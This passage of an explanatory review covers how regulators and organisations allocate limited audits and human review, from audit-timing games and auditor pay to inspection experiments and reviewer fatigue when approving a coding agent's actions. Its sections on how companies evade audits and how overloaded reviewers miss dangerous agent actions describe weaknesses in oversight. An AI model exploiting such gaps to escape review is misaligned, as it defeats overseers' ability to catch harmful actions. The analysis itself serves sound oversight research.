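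Burnat and Davidson show that dividing a regulator's resources in proportion to the size of each harm isn't always best. In their example, two harms are equally large and equally important, but the statistic for the first becomes accurate with less privacy budget than the statistic for the second. An equal division makes the first statistic more accurate than necessary, so moving some of its budget to the second reduces the gap.

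The paper also proposes a method that predicts the developer's reaction and adjusts the division step by step. Compared with an equal division, it reduced the gap by 5–14 per cent when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44 per cent when some mattered more. When some mattered more, it also beat a division in proportion to importance by 13–20 per cent, which is a better measure of what predicting the reaction adds. With the smallest privacy budget, the methods did about equally well. All the data were synthetic, and the simulated developers followed the model's assumptions exactly.

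### Gaming repeated reports

Some laws require companies to report on their systems repeatedly. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated 12 rounds of reporting in which a company could exaggerate a performance score by five percentage points.

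A company that knew which rounds the auditor would check could report honestly in those and exaggerate in the others, and none of the five audit policies caught it. Under one policy, the auditor would switch to auditing every round once it found a suspicious gap, but the company never let it see one. In all 30 runs, an auditor that kept its randomly chosen rounds secret caught both a company that exaggerated in every round and one that guessed which rounds were safe. So a regulator that wants to deter companies should publish how often it will audit but not when.

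A company can also use a small sample to conceal an exaggerated score. The simulated auditor allowed for sampling error, which for a score near 50 per cent is about 3 points with 1,000 cases and 10 points with 100. A company that cut its sample to 100 could exaggerate its score by five points and stay within that allowance, even if the auditor checked every round. With a minimum sample size, the auditor caught this at the first audit, but the requirement would also flag a company that genuinely has few cases.

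Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers to make these tactics possible and didn't model what the company gains from them. The simulation therefore identifies weaknesses in audit rules but can't show how often companies exploit them.

### Paying the auditors

Auditors respond to incentives too. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) consider a proposal in which governments license private regulators and every AI company has to hire one. A regulator can spend money on good tests, or save it and detect nothing. Companies can see its choice before they decide how safe to be.

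Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay these regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator is paid only if it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe company. The table shows regulators' profits when good tests cost 1, the payment is 1.2 and good tests catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies.

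| What companies do | Bounty, good tests | Bounty, no tests | Vigilant payment, good tests | Vigilant payment, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act safely only if the regulator has good tests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row matters most. Good tests deter companies from causing harm, so a regulator that relies on bounties has nobody to catch and loses money. With the vigilant payment, good tests are worth buying if the payment exceeds their cost.

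Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied whoever was doing well. Under bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Under vigilant payments, many but not all regulators invested when the risks justified it. The other rows of the table help explain why some did not. If companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by dropping its tests, and if companies are never safe, a payment of 1.2 is too small to persuade regulators to start testing. A larger payment would solve the second problem but could lead to excessive regulation where the risks are low.

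The vigilant payment also depends on the government finding out what the regulators missed, which it always does in the model. If it found only half the misses, a regulator with no tests would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make good tests worthwhile. So even with private regulators, the government still needs to be able to check AI companies itself.

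### Lenient treatment for firms that report themselves

Some firms will break the rules whatever the regulator does. In 1994, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a model of when a regulator should let such firms confess for a smaller fine. They recommended setting the fine for confessing just below the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Breaking the rules then costs about as much as before, so deterrence hardly changes, but the regulator no longer needs to investigate the firms that confess.

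Suppose ten of the 40 firms would each save $3 million by skipping the safety work and the other 30 would each save $2 million. The regulator can't tell which firms are in which group. It promises to audit 13 per cent of the firms that don't confess, so a violator that doesn't confess would pay $2.08 million on average. A firm that confesses pays $2.05 million.

- The ten firms skip the work and confess, because confessing is slightly cheaper than keeping quiet.
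- The other 30 do the work, because both options would cost them more than the $2 million they would save.

Confessions reduce the average number of audits the regulator needs to keep its promise from 5.2 a year to 3.9, and the regulator learns of all ten violations instead of roughly one. The firms also pay a much smaller penalty for certain instead of facing a small chance of a $20 million one, which helps those that dislike risk.

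The discount has to be small. If the fine for confessing were $1.5 million, the other 30 firms would also skip the work, confess and keep $500,000 each. The threat of an audit also has to be credible, because a firm that expects no audits will confess only if confessing costs nothing. A regulator with four auditing teams would struggle to carry out 5.2 audits if nobody confessed.

Leniency works better for harm that has already happened than for safety work that is still undone. If confessing also meant doing the $3 million of work immediately, the ten firms would keep quiet. Reports of past incidents avoid part of this problem. But a company might still confess to a minor incident to draw attention away from a serious one, so the regulator would have to check some reports.

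### How far to trust the assumptions

The 12.5 per cent threshold assumes that firms know their chance of being audited, that the regulator knows how much firms save by not complying, and that courts will impose the full penalty. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Audit chance needed | Firms that four audits can deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 31 |
| Audits detect 40% of violations, not 80% | 25% | 15 |
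| Courts uphold only half the penalties | 25% | 15 |
| Firms think audits are half as likely as they are | 25% | 15 |
| Firms can pay only $5m before going bankrupt | 50% | 7 |
| Skipping the work saves $20m | Impossible | 0 |

The last row may matter most for the leading AI developers. If a few months' delay costs a company more than the average penalty for an audited violation, even the certainty of an audit won't deter it. The regulator then needs a larger penalty or a different kind of control, such as the power to block a release. For a small start-up, raising the penalty adds no deterrence once it is large enough to bankrupt the company.

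Regulators also rarely know what a firm saves by breaking the rules. Suppose the savings are spread evenly between $1 million and $3 million and the regulator can't tell which firms save most. Random audits of all 40 firms would then deter about 12 of them, compared with none in the original example. Limiting the audits to a list of 31 firms would deter about 16, and limiting them to 21 would deter all 21. Concentrating the audits still helps, but less than in the original example, and the best list is shorter.

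The models differ in how much calculation they assume firms do. In Bova and colleagues' simulation, companies only copy successful competitors, and most of the predicted deterrence remains. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the random equilibrium of the inspection game is generally unstable when the players adjust gradually, so real audit and violation rates might rise and fall in cycles. Firms may also do safety work because their engineers insist on it or their customers ask for it, and then fewer audits would be enough. Inspection records from other industries give some idea of how strongly real firms react, but no formula can give the size of that reaction for AI companies.

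## Simulations of policy selection and human review

The six-control example started with an effectiveness figure for each control, but nobody has such figures for most proposed AI policies. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate these figures, then used a computer search to find good combinations of measures.

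### Choosing among dozens of measures

The study covers three harms that generative AI could cause in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had already suggested ways to reduce each one, including 31 measures against political manipulation, such as teaching digital literacy in schools or having outsiders audit technology companies' models. Those 31 measures can form more than two billion different sets, and choosing among them resembles the knapsack problem.

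Barnett and colleagues scored each set on three things:

- **Harm reduction:** a language model rewrote three short stories about the harm as if the measures were law. It then rated the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, each from 1 to 5. The fall in these ratings is the harm reduction.
- **Cost:** the four authors rated each measure from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and the ratings are added up across the set.
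- **Public preference:** members of the public rated how much they agreed with each measure and how urgent it was. The score is the average across the set.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of measures, combines parts of the high-scoring ones to make new sets, and occasionally adds or drops a measure at random. It repeats this until the scores stop improving, but the final set may not be the best possible one.

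| Weight on harm, cost and preference | Average number of measures | Fall in severity | Fall in people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |
| Half harm, half preference | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Half harm, half cost | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| Half harm, a quarter each for the others | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| A third each | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |

Sets of about three measures achieved 95 per cent of the reduction in severity that sets of about eleven achieved. The larger sets also included measures that could not be carried out. For example, the search chose 12 measures against sensationalism, but at least one expert had judged four of them legally or technically impossible.

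With equal weights, the search usually chose a single measure, partly because costs add up while preference is averaged. Adding a slightly less popular second measure therefore raises a set's total cost and lowers its average preference.

Barnett and colleagues compare different weights but not different search methods, leaving greedy rules and integer programming for later work. They could have run a simpler check for political manipulation by scoring every set of up to three measures. Excluding the measures that the experts ruled out leaves 22, which form only 1,793 such sets. The genetic algorithm scored about 200 sets per round, so scoring them all would take about as many evaluations as nine rounds.

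### What the severity scores measure

The language model's ratings are meant to stand in for the public's, but members of the public hardly agreed with one another. Six or seven people rated each of 234 stories, and their agreement averaged 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Averaging over more people makes the human ratings more reliable. Barnett and colleagues had 109 people rate 18 further stories, with about 36 ratings per story. If the typical correlation between two people's ratings is 0.07, an average over six or seven people has a reliability of about 0.33, and an average over 36 has a reliability of about 0.73. On those 18 stories, the model's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with the human averages. With so few stories, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

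The model probably ranks stories in roughly the order that an average reader would, but a fall of 1.76 points on its scale may not equal a fall of 1.76 points on a reader's. The gap of 0.09 between the sets of eleven and three is too small to interpret, especially since each average covers only two runs per harm. The search also inflates the scores, because it keeps the highest-scoring sets out of a large number, and some of those score highly because the model happened to rate them too generously.

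A bigger problem is that the model writing the stories also determines how well each law works. In one story about unemployment, AI has replaced a journalist. In the rewritten version, her old newspaper has rediscovered its human voice and moves its readers, but she still doesn't have her job back. The story is more cheerful, but the harm it is supposed to measure has barely changed. Stories of about 300 words also leave little room for eleven laws to have separate effects, which could be one reason the extra measures seemed to add so little.

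Barnett and colleagues say explicitly that they measure perceived harm. They offer the method as a way to decide which policies deserve proper study, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. The finding that a few policies can provide most of the benefit is plausible and fits the diminishing returns in the earlier models, but the simulation is weak evidence for it.

The cost ratings have problems too. The four experts agreed only moderately (0.48 on a similar scale), and they rated each measure's cost to whoever carries it out. A government order that companies check facts is therefore rated 1, while news publishers checking all their stories is rated 3. A search for low-cost measures will favour the order over the work it requires.

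### Fitting reviews into reviewers' time

Many measures rely on people checking what AI systems produce, and those people have limited time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as a throughput condition:

- Number of items × time per item ≤ reviewers' available time

Suppose a bank's AI system drafts 600 loan decisions a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all properly would take 200 hours. If five reviewers have 30 hours each, they can review 450 decisions properly or spend 15 minutes on each of the 600.

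Overload can be hard to notice. Suppose 5 per cent of the drafts contain an error and a proper review catches 80 per cent of errors. With enough time, the reviewers would catch 24 of the 30 errors each week. If they review only 450 drafts, they catch about 18. The bank then records fewer errors than before, although twice as many get through.

Doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years if the workload grows by 30 per cent a year and capacity is otherwise fixed. Slowing the growth has a more lasting effect, so Naito proposes limiting how much enters review and making long or numerous submissions more burdensome for the sender. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, these measures delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with only adding capacity. The advantage disappeared in most runs if the effect on workload wore off within about six years.

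The proposal is meant for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and courts. A bank using its own AI system can slow it down instead. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis because nobody has measured how much careful review a given institution can do.

Patent examination provides real-world evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. US examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017). Each promotion typically cuts their time allowance by 10 to 15 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions. Afterwards, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

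Promotion can change other things about an examiner's work, so time may not explain the whole effect. The direction of the mistakes also depends on patent law. The office presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to reject it has to grant it. In human review of AI, the output also often goes ahead unless someone objects. If the system instead blocked every action until a reviewer had justified it, rushed reviewers might block too much.

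### Reviewing the riskiest cases first

When reviewers can't check everything, the order in which they check it matters. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, Arslan (2026) simulated a disaster in which AI agents allocate scarce hospital beds. Patients come in medically identical pairs that differ in one attribute, such as nationality or religion. If the two get different outcomes, the decision was biased. Some agents assess patients, others allocate beds, and two audit the decisions. All the agents run on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model.

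With unlimited capacity, the auditors reviewed every biased decision and caught 82 per cent of them. When limited to one review per time step, they reviewed 66 per cent of the biased decisions but caught 86 per cent of those. The overload left some cases unreviewed but didn't make the reviews worse. This may not hold for human reviewers, because the auditors were language models, which don't get tired or hurry as the queue grows.

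Arslan then reran the overloaded simulations, but had the auditors start with decisions that denied treatment or whose written reasons mentioned a protected attribute, instead of working in order of arrival.

| | First come, first served | Riskiest first |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions reviewed | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Biased decisions caught | 56.2% | 79.2% |

The rise in reviews is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the rise in the catch rate is not (p = 0.092). The samples are small, with 32 biased decisions in the original runs and 24 in the reruns. The auditors caught 18 of the 32 with the old queue and 19 of the 24 with the new one, so the number they missed fell from 14 to 5.

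The risk ranking also had a better warning sign than most organisations will have. A decision counts as biased when two identical patients get different outcomes, which often means that one of them was denied a bed. Putting denials first is therefore close to sorting decisions by whether they are biased.

### Tired reviewers

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models why having a person approve everything an AI agent does could reduce safety.

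Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, of which 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. A filter that combines fixed rules with a language model gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes at first, but after a set number of reviews, its chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

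| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse than sending only some, because the reviewer uses up attention on harmless actions before reaching dangerous ones. The best share to send changes little as the reviewer's stamina rises from 10 reviews to 50, which helps a manager who doesn't know how soon reviewers tire.

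Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. One person labelled all the actions, which are deliberately difficult, so the percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for real systems.

The result also depends on the order of review. If the reviewer could see all 125 actions at once and start with the highest scores, sending the rest as well would do no harm in this model, because the low-risk actions would come last. So a full daily batch of records could go to review, sorted with the riskiest first. But a coding agent's actions arrive one at a time and hold up the work until someone answers, so the filter has to leave some out.

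### Supervising work of middling difficulty

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a rule for dividing supervised work among tasks that an AI system does well or badly. It is a "water-filling" rule, named after a method for dividing a transmitter's power among radio channels. If the AI gets a task right a fraction s of the time before anyone corrects it, the task's share is proportional to:

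- s × √(s × (1 − s))

A task receives the most human review when the AI gets it right 75 per cent of the time. It receives a quarter as much when the AI is right 20 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent as much when the AI is right 99 per cent of the time. Azevedo's explanation is that very weak work needs too much redoing, while reviewers rarely find anything wrong with very strong work.

The water-filling rule is for deciding how much supervised work to give the AI, though it is easy to misread as a guide to where reviewers should spend their hours. Suppose the AI's tasks are already set and reviewers correct 65 per cent of the errors in what they read. By Azevedo's correction formula, 100 reviews of the task with 20 per cent success correct 52 errors, while 100 reviews of the task with 75 per cent success correct about 16. If the errors are equally harmful, reviewers should concentrate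 on the task with the lower success rate. The rule makes more sense when a manager can take that task away from the AI.

A second formula gives the smallest share of outputs that people must review to reach a quality target:

- Share to review = (target − s) ÷ ((1 − s) × fraction of errors that reviewers correct)

If the target is 80 per cent accuracy, the AI is right 55 per cent of the time and reviewers correct 65 per cent of the errors they review, they must review at least 85 per cent of outputs. With 1,000 outputs a week and ten minutes per review, that takes about 142 hours a week. If reviewers corrected only half of the errors, the required share would be 111 per cent, so even reviewing every output would miss the target and the organisation would need a better AI system or better reviewers.

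In Azevedo's simulations, sending work to the right reviewer and giving some items priority raised average quality from 0.545 to 0.579 on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting priorities gained almost nothing when the AI was equally good at every task. Azevedo describes the priority rule as reviewing uncertain items first, but the paper's formula gives the highest priority to tasks that the AI nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. All the controlled tests use synthetic data generated from the theory's assumptions, and Azevedo didn't compare the rule with strong alternatives.

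### Learning where human labels help most

The methods so far need an estimate of risk or quality before the reviews begin. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, tested what happens when an organisation has to form that estimate during the reviews.

In their setting, an AI system makes cheap predictions for many tasks, such as how customers would answer each question in a survey. People supply the true answers, or labels, which correct the AI's estimates. A task is difficult if human answers still vary a lot after taking the AI's prediction into account. The expected squared error for a task is its difficulty divided by its number of labels. If the difficulties are known, the best number of labels for each task is proportional to:

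- √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per label)

Suppose two equally important tasks have difficulties of 4 and 1, and there are 30 labels. Splitting the labels equally gives a total error of 4/15 + 1/15, or 0.33. The rule gives the harder task 20 labels and the easier one 10, which lowers the error to 0.30. With the rule, 27 labels would be enough to match the equal split's error.

When task difficulties are unknown, Ye and colleagues start with three labels per task. They then assign each further label to the task where it seems likely to reduce error most, with a bonus for tasks whose difficulty is still uncertain. They compared this method with dividing the labels equally among tasks and using the AI's predictions in the same way.

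In a synthetic test with 100 questions, the learning method matched the equal split with 18 to 22.7 per cent fewer labels. The reduction was at most 4.5 per cent on a real survey of more than 2,000 people, for which a language model had predicted each person's answers to 68 questions. The table shows the total squared error across the 68 questions, multiplied by 100.

| Human labels | Equal split | Difficulty learned along the way | Difficulty known in advance |
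|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 45.5 |
| 2,000 | 25.2 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| 3,000 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 4,000 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 |

Knowing the difficulty of each question reduced the error by 8 to 10 per cent at every budget. Learning the difficulties did not reduce it at 1,000 labels, but reduced it by about 3 per cent at 2,000 and about 4 per cent at 4,000. Splitting the labels equally was better than learning the difficulties below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question.

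The shortfall comes mainly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few people all happen to say yes, the question looks easy, so the method moves on while its estimate is still wrong. A larger bonus for uncertainty reduces this problem.

The gains also depend on how much the tasks differ. When Ye and colleagues altered the survey data to make the questions similarly difficult, the equal split did best. When they made the differences larger than in the real survey, the learning method's error was up to 18 per cent lower than the equal split's. It was up to 40 per cent lower when importance, cost and difficulty all varied together.

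### When risk has to be learned

An organisation can check the throughput condition using only the number of items and the time each takes to review. It can therefore find out that it is short of reviewers before it knows which cases are dangerous.

The gains from Arslan's queue and Turan's filter depend on knowing something about risk in advance. If the warning signs were unrelated to bias, reordering the queue would not help on average. If the filter's scores were no better than chance, the best policy would be to send every action to the reviewer, because even a tired reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions and none are caught without review. Barnett and colleagues' search depends even more on advance estimates, because nothing in it corrects the language model's guesses about which laws work.

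Azevedo's rule could use success rates learned from an organisation's own records, but only if those records include the AI's work before people correct it. An AI that is right 55 per cent of the time appears to be right 84 per cent if reviewers read everything and fix 65 per cent of the errors. A manager who saw only the corrected work might cut back on reviews, and quality would fall towards 55 per cent.

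Ye and colleagues show that some of the benefit of targeting remains when risk has to be learned, provided that the tasks differ enough and there are plenty of labels. Their method improves the accuracy of estimates rather than preventing harm, and audited companies, unlike survey questions, might change their behaviour to avoid attention. But early luck could mislead an auditor in the same way, because a few clean audits don't rule out occasional failures, so some checks on companies that look safe are worth continuing.

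The number of checks available may matter most. A company that reviews thousands of AI outputs a day could collect 24 results for each type of task within hours or days. A regulator that can audit four of 40 firms a year would need 240 years to average 24 audits per firm. The threshold of 24 comes from one survey and will differ elsewhere, but such a regulator can't learn which firms to audit from its own audits alone. It needs information from other sources, or it should spread its audits more evenly.

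## Inspection studies from pollution control, workplace safety and tax

Regulators of factories, workplaces and taxpayers carry out far more than four checks a year, and in a few cases the checks were assigned at random. Random assignment makes the checked and unchecked groups similar on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the check.

### Inspecting dangerous workplaces

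*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety regulator had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

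The same three researchers later studied the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and, even with help from the states, can visit fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Each year OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates, but many of its local offices didn't have the staff to inspect every workplace on their list. Because of this shortage, an office would enter the number it could manage and software would pick that many at random, which created the experiment.

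Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over the next five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

The comparison covers about 16,000 cases of a workplace appearing on a year's list, but the estimate is still imprecise. Workplaces that the software picked had about 3.5 per cent fewer serious injuries than the rest, with a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points either way. The effect per inspection is larger than this difference because, within four years, inspectors visited only about four-fifths of the picked workplaces and also visited more than a quarter of the others.

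Employers also report the injuries themselves. An inspection might lead them to keep fuller records, which would hide part of the benefit, or to conceal injuries, which would exaggerate it. When Johnson and colleagues left out every workplace that OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping, the estimated fall in injuries grew slightly, from 3.5 to 4 per cent. This is consistent with fuller record-keeping but doesn't rule out concealment. OSHA checked a random sample of the reports against employers' own logs and found little misreporting.

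### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. Those plants complied only slightly better than the comparison group.

The likely reason is that the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit, so a visit to a moderate polluter had few consequences. When inspectors chose, they visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit a plant ten times if they expected it to be among the dirtiest.

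Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to fit a model of how the regulator picks plants and how plants respond. In simulations using the model, an inspection targeted by the regulator cuts pollution three times as much as a random one. The weak effect of the extra visits was measured in the experiment itself. The inspectors' information was still poor, and the model implies that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

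OSHA's random inspections may have worked better because OSHA picked at random only from lists of workplaces with high injury rates. Workplaces on its main list had more than five times the average injury rate for private employers, and those on its reserve list had about three times the average. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

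Gujarat also requires many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and measure pollution. In the ordinary system, a plant chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

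- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

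Auditors usually charged suspiciously little compared with what a proper audit cost. For a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, that cost was up to about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

To see how honest the auditors were, the researchers also arranged repeat measurements at some plants in the ordinary system, without telling the auditors.

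| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent and pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

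Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The ordinary system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. A reviewer who checked only that these safeguards existed would have approved the system, even though nearly three in ten readings were falsely reported as compliant.

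Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. If they are right, these controls have increasing returns, which is when a greedy rule can fail. A government that copied only the cheapest change could not expect the same results.

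### Reports from third parties

Tax authorities can also get honest information by asking someone with less reason to lie than the taxpayer. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. In the paper's 2010 draft, the evasion rate was 0.3 per cent for income that a third party had reported and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer reported.

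In Denmark, third parties reported 95 per cent of all income. People hid about 2 per cent of income overall, and almost nine-tenths of the hidden income was in the 5 per cent that no third party reported. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the research, attributes the country's low evasion more to this reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. However, third-party reporting was not randomly assigned, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways.

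An auditor with limited time should therefore look first at what nobody else can confirm. For AI, a cloud company's records could confirm how much computing power a developer used, and a hospital's could confirm how often a diagnostic system was wrong. It is harder to think of an outsider who could confirm what a developer found in its private safety tests.

### Threats that people know about

In the Danish experiment's second year, the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters increased self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. People audited the year before also reported substantially more income. Both results support the deterrence models.

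OSHA's inspections seem not to have reduced injuries at workplaces that inspectors never visited. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on a list for possible inspection. Being just above the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by about 30 percentage points. Among workplaces that weren't picked for inspection, those just above the cutoff had about as many injuries the following year as those just below it.

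The difference between the two countries makes sense because the Danish letters told people about the threat of an audit, while OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoff for the list changed from year to year. Similarly, a secret list deterred nobody in the earlier example with 40 firms and four audits. But the OSHA estimates, with margins of error of about 6 to 12 per cent, are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

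### Finding violations and preventing harm

A regulator that wants to choose better which sites to inspect has to decide what to predict. It could predict which sites are most likely to break a rule, which have the most expected harm, or where an inspection would prevent the most harm. These criteria can select different sites, as in this invented example.

| Site | Chance of finding a violation | Injuries expected without a check | Share that a check would prevent | Injuries prevented |
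|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with untidy records | 90% | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Old foundry | 60% | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Fast-growing packaging plant | 40% | 12 | 20% | 2.4 |

An inspector judged by the number of violations found would go to the warehouse and prevent almost no injuries. The foundry has the most injuries, but most of them come from old equipment that an inspection won't change.

Only the last column matters for reducing harm, and it is the hardest to estimate. A regulator can predict where injuries will happen from injury records alone, but to predict how many an inspection would prevent, it needs to compare similar sites with and without an inspection. OSHA made this comparison possible by picking sites at random. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate, for each workplace, how many injuries would happen and how many an inspection would prevent, then tested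 the estimates on workplaces that weren't used to train the models.

"Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting: Evidence from OSHA" found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most. It could have prevented nearly as many by inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries. That would follow if inspections prevent a similar percentage of injuries everywhere, because they would then prevent the most injuries at the workplaces that have the most.

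Ranking workplaces by the predicted effect of inspection is harder than ranking them by predicted injuries, and may not be better. In a check using only the 2007–2010 lists, the estimated benefit of inspection was somewhat larger at the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries than at those with the highest predicted effects, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Ranking by predicted harm looks like a sensible start for a regulator with good harm records and no randomised data.

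Many targeting systems predict violations instead, because inspectors record those routinely. *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (Hino, Benami and Brooks, 2018) predicted which US facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection. US regulators oversee more than 300,000 facilities under the Clean Water Act and inspect fewer than 10 per cent of them a year, according to *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (Stanford News).

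Sending inspectors to the facilities with the highest predicted risk could find more than seven times as many violations if the choice of facilities were unrestricted. When Hino and colleagues gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept to each state's inspection budget, the number of violations found only doubled. Both figures are predictions from past data. SIEPR's *Innovations in Environmental Compliance*, a Stanford policy brief, recommends combining such models with local knowledge of which violations matter most.

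That knowledge is essential where nearly everyone breaks some rule. E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that between 2020 and 2024, US inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the 5,499 large producers of hazardous waste they inspected. A model that predicted a violation at every site would have been right 85 per cent of the time, but it would not have helped inspectors choose between sites.

### Results only where inspectors went

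A targeting model is trained on past inspections, so it has results only for the sites that inspectors visited. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If inspectors visit small factories only after a complaint, the records will make small factories look worse than they are. If they never visit a new kind of factory, the model's predictions for it will be based on other factories that may be quite different.

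Adding data doesn't necessarily help, because new data come from the sites the model selects for inspection. If the model wrongly rates a site as safe, the site isn't inspected, so no inspection result can correct the rating.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem with hazardous waste. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* describes a model that predicts where inspectors would find severe violations. Based on inspection records from about 2 per cent of sites, using the model would raise the share of inspections that find a severe violation by 46 per cent. This estimate may not apply to the other 98 per cent of sites.

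The researchers and the agency therefore ran a field test over several years. The model chose half of the sites to inspect and the EPA chose the other half, according to a Bay Area Science notice for a talk on the project. The model's choices outperformed the agency's by 79 per cent, a better result than predicted from the records. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* gives the gain as 82 per cent and says the EPA has since extended the model to the whole country.

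This test is the strongest evidence here that a statistical model can choose inspections better than experienced officials. But it counted severe violations, not the pollution the inspections prevented. The old records understated the model's advantage in this case, but records in another field could just as easily overstate it.

Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026) reports that England's Environment Agency is also replacing routine, time-based inspections with risk-based ones, using machine learning.

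### Keeping some checks random

Random checks are the most direct way to correct for selective records because they show what the whole population looks like, but a random check usually finds fewer problems than a targeted one.

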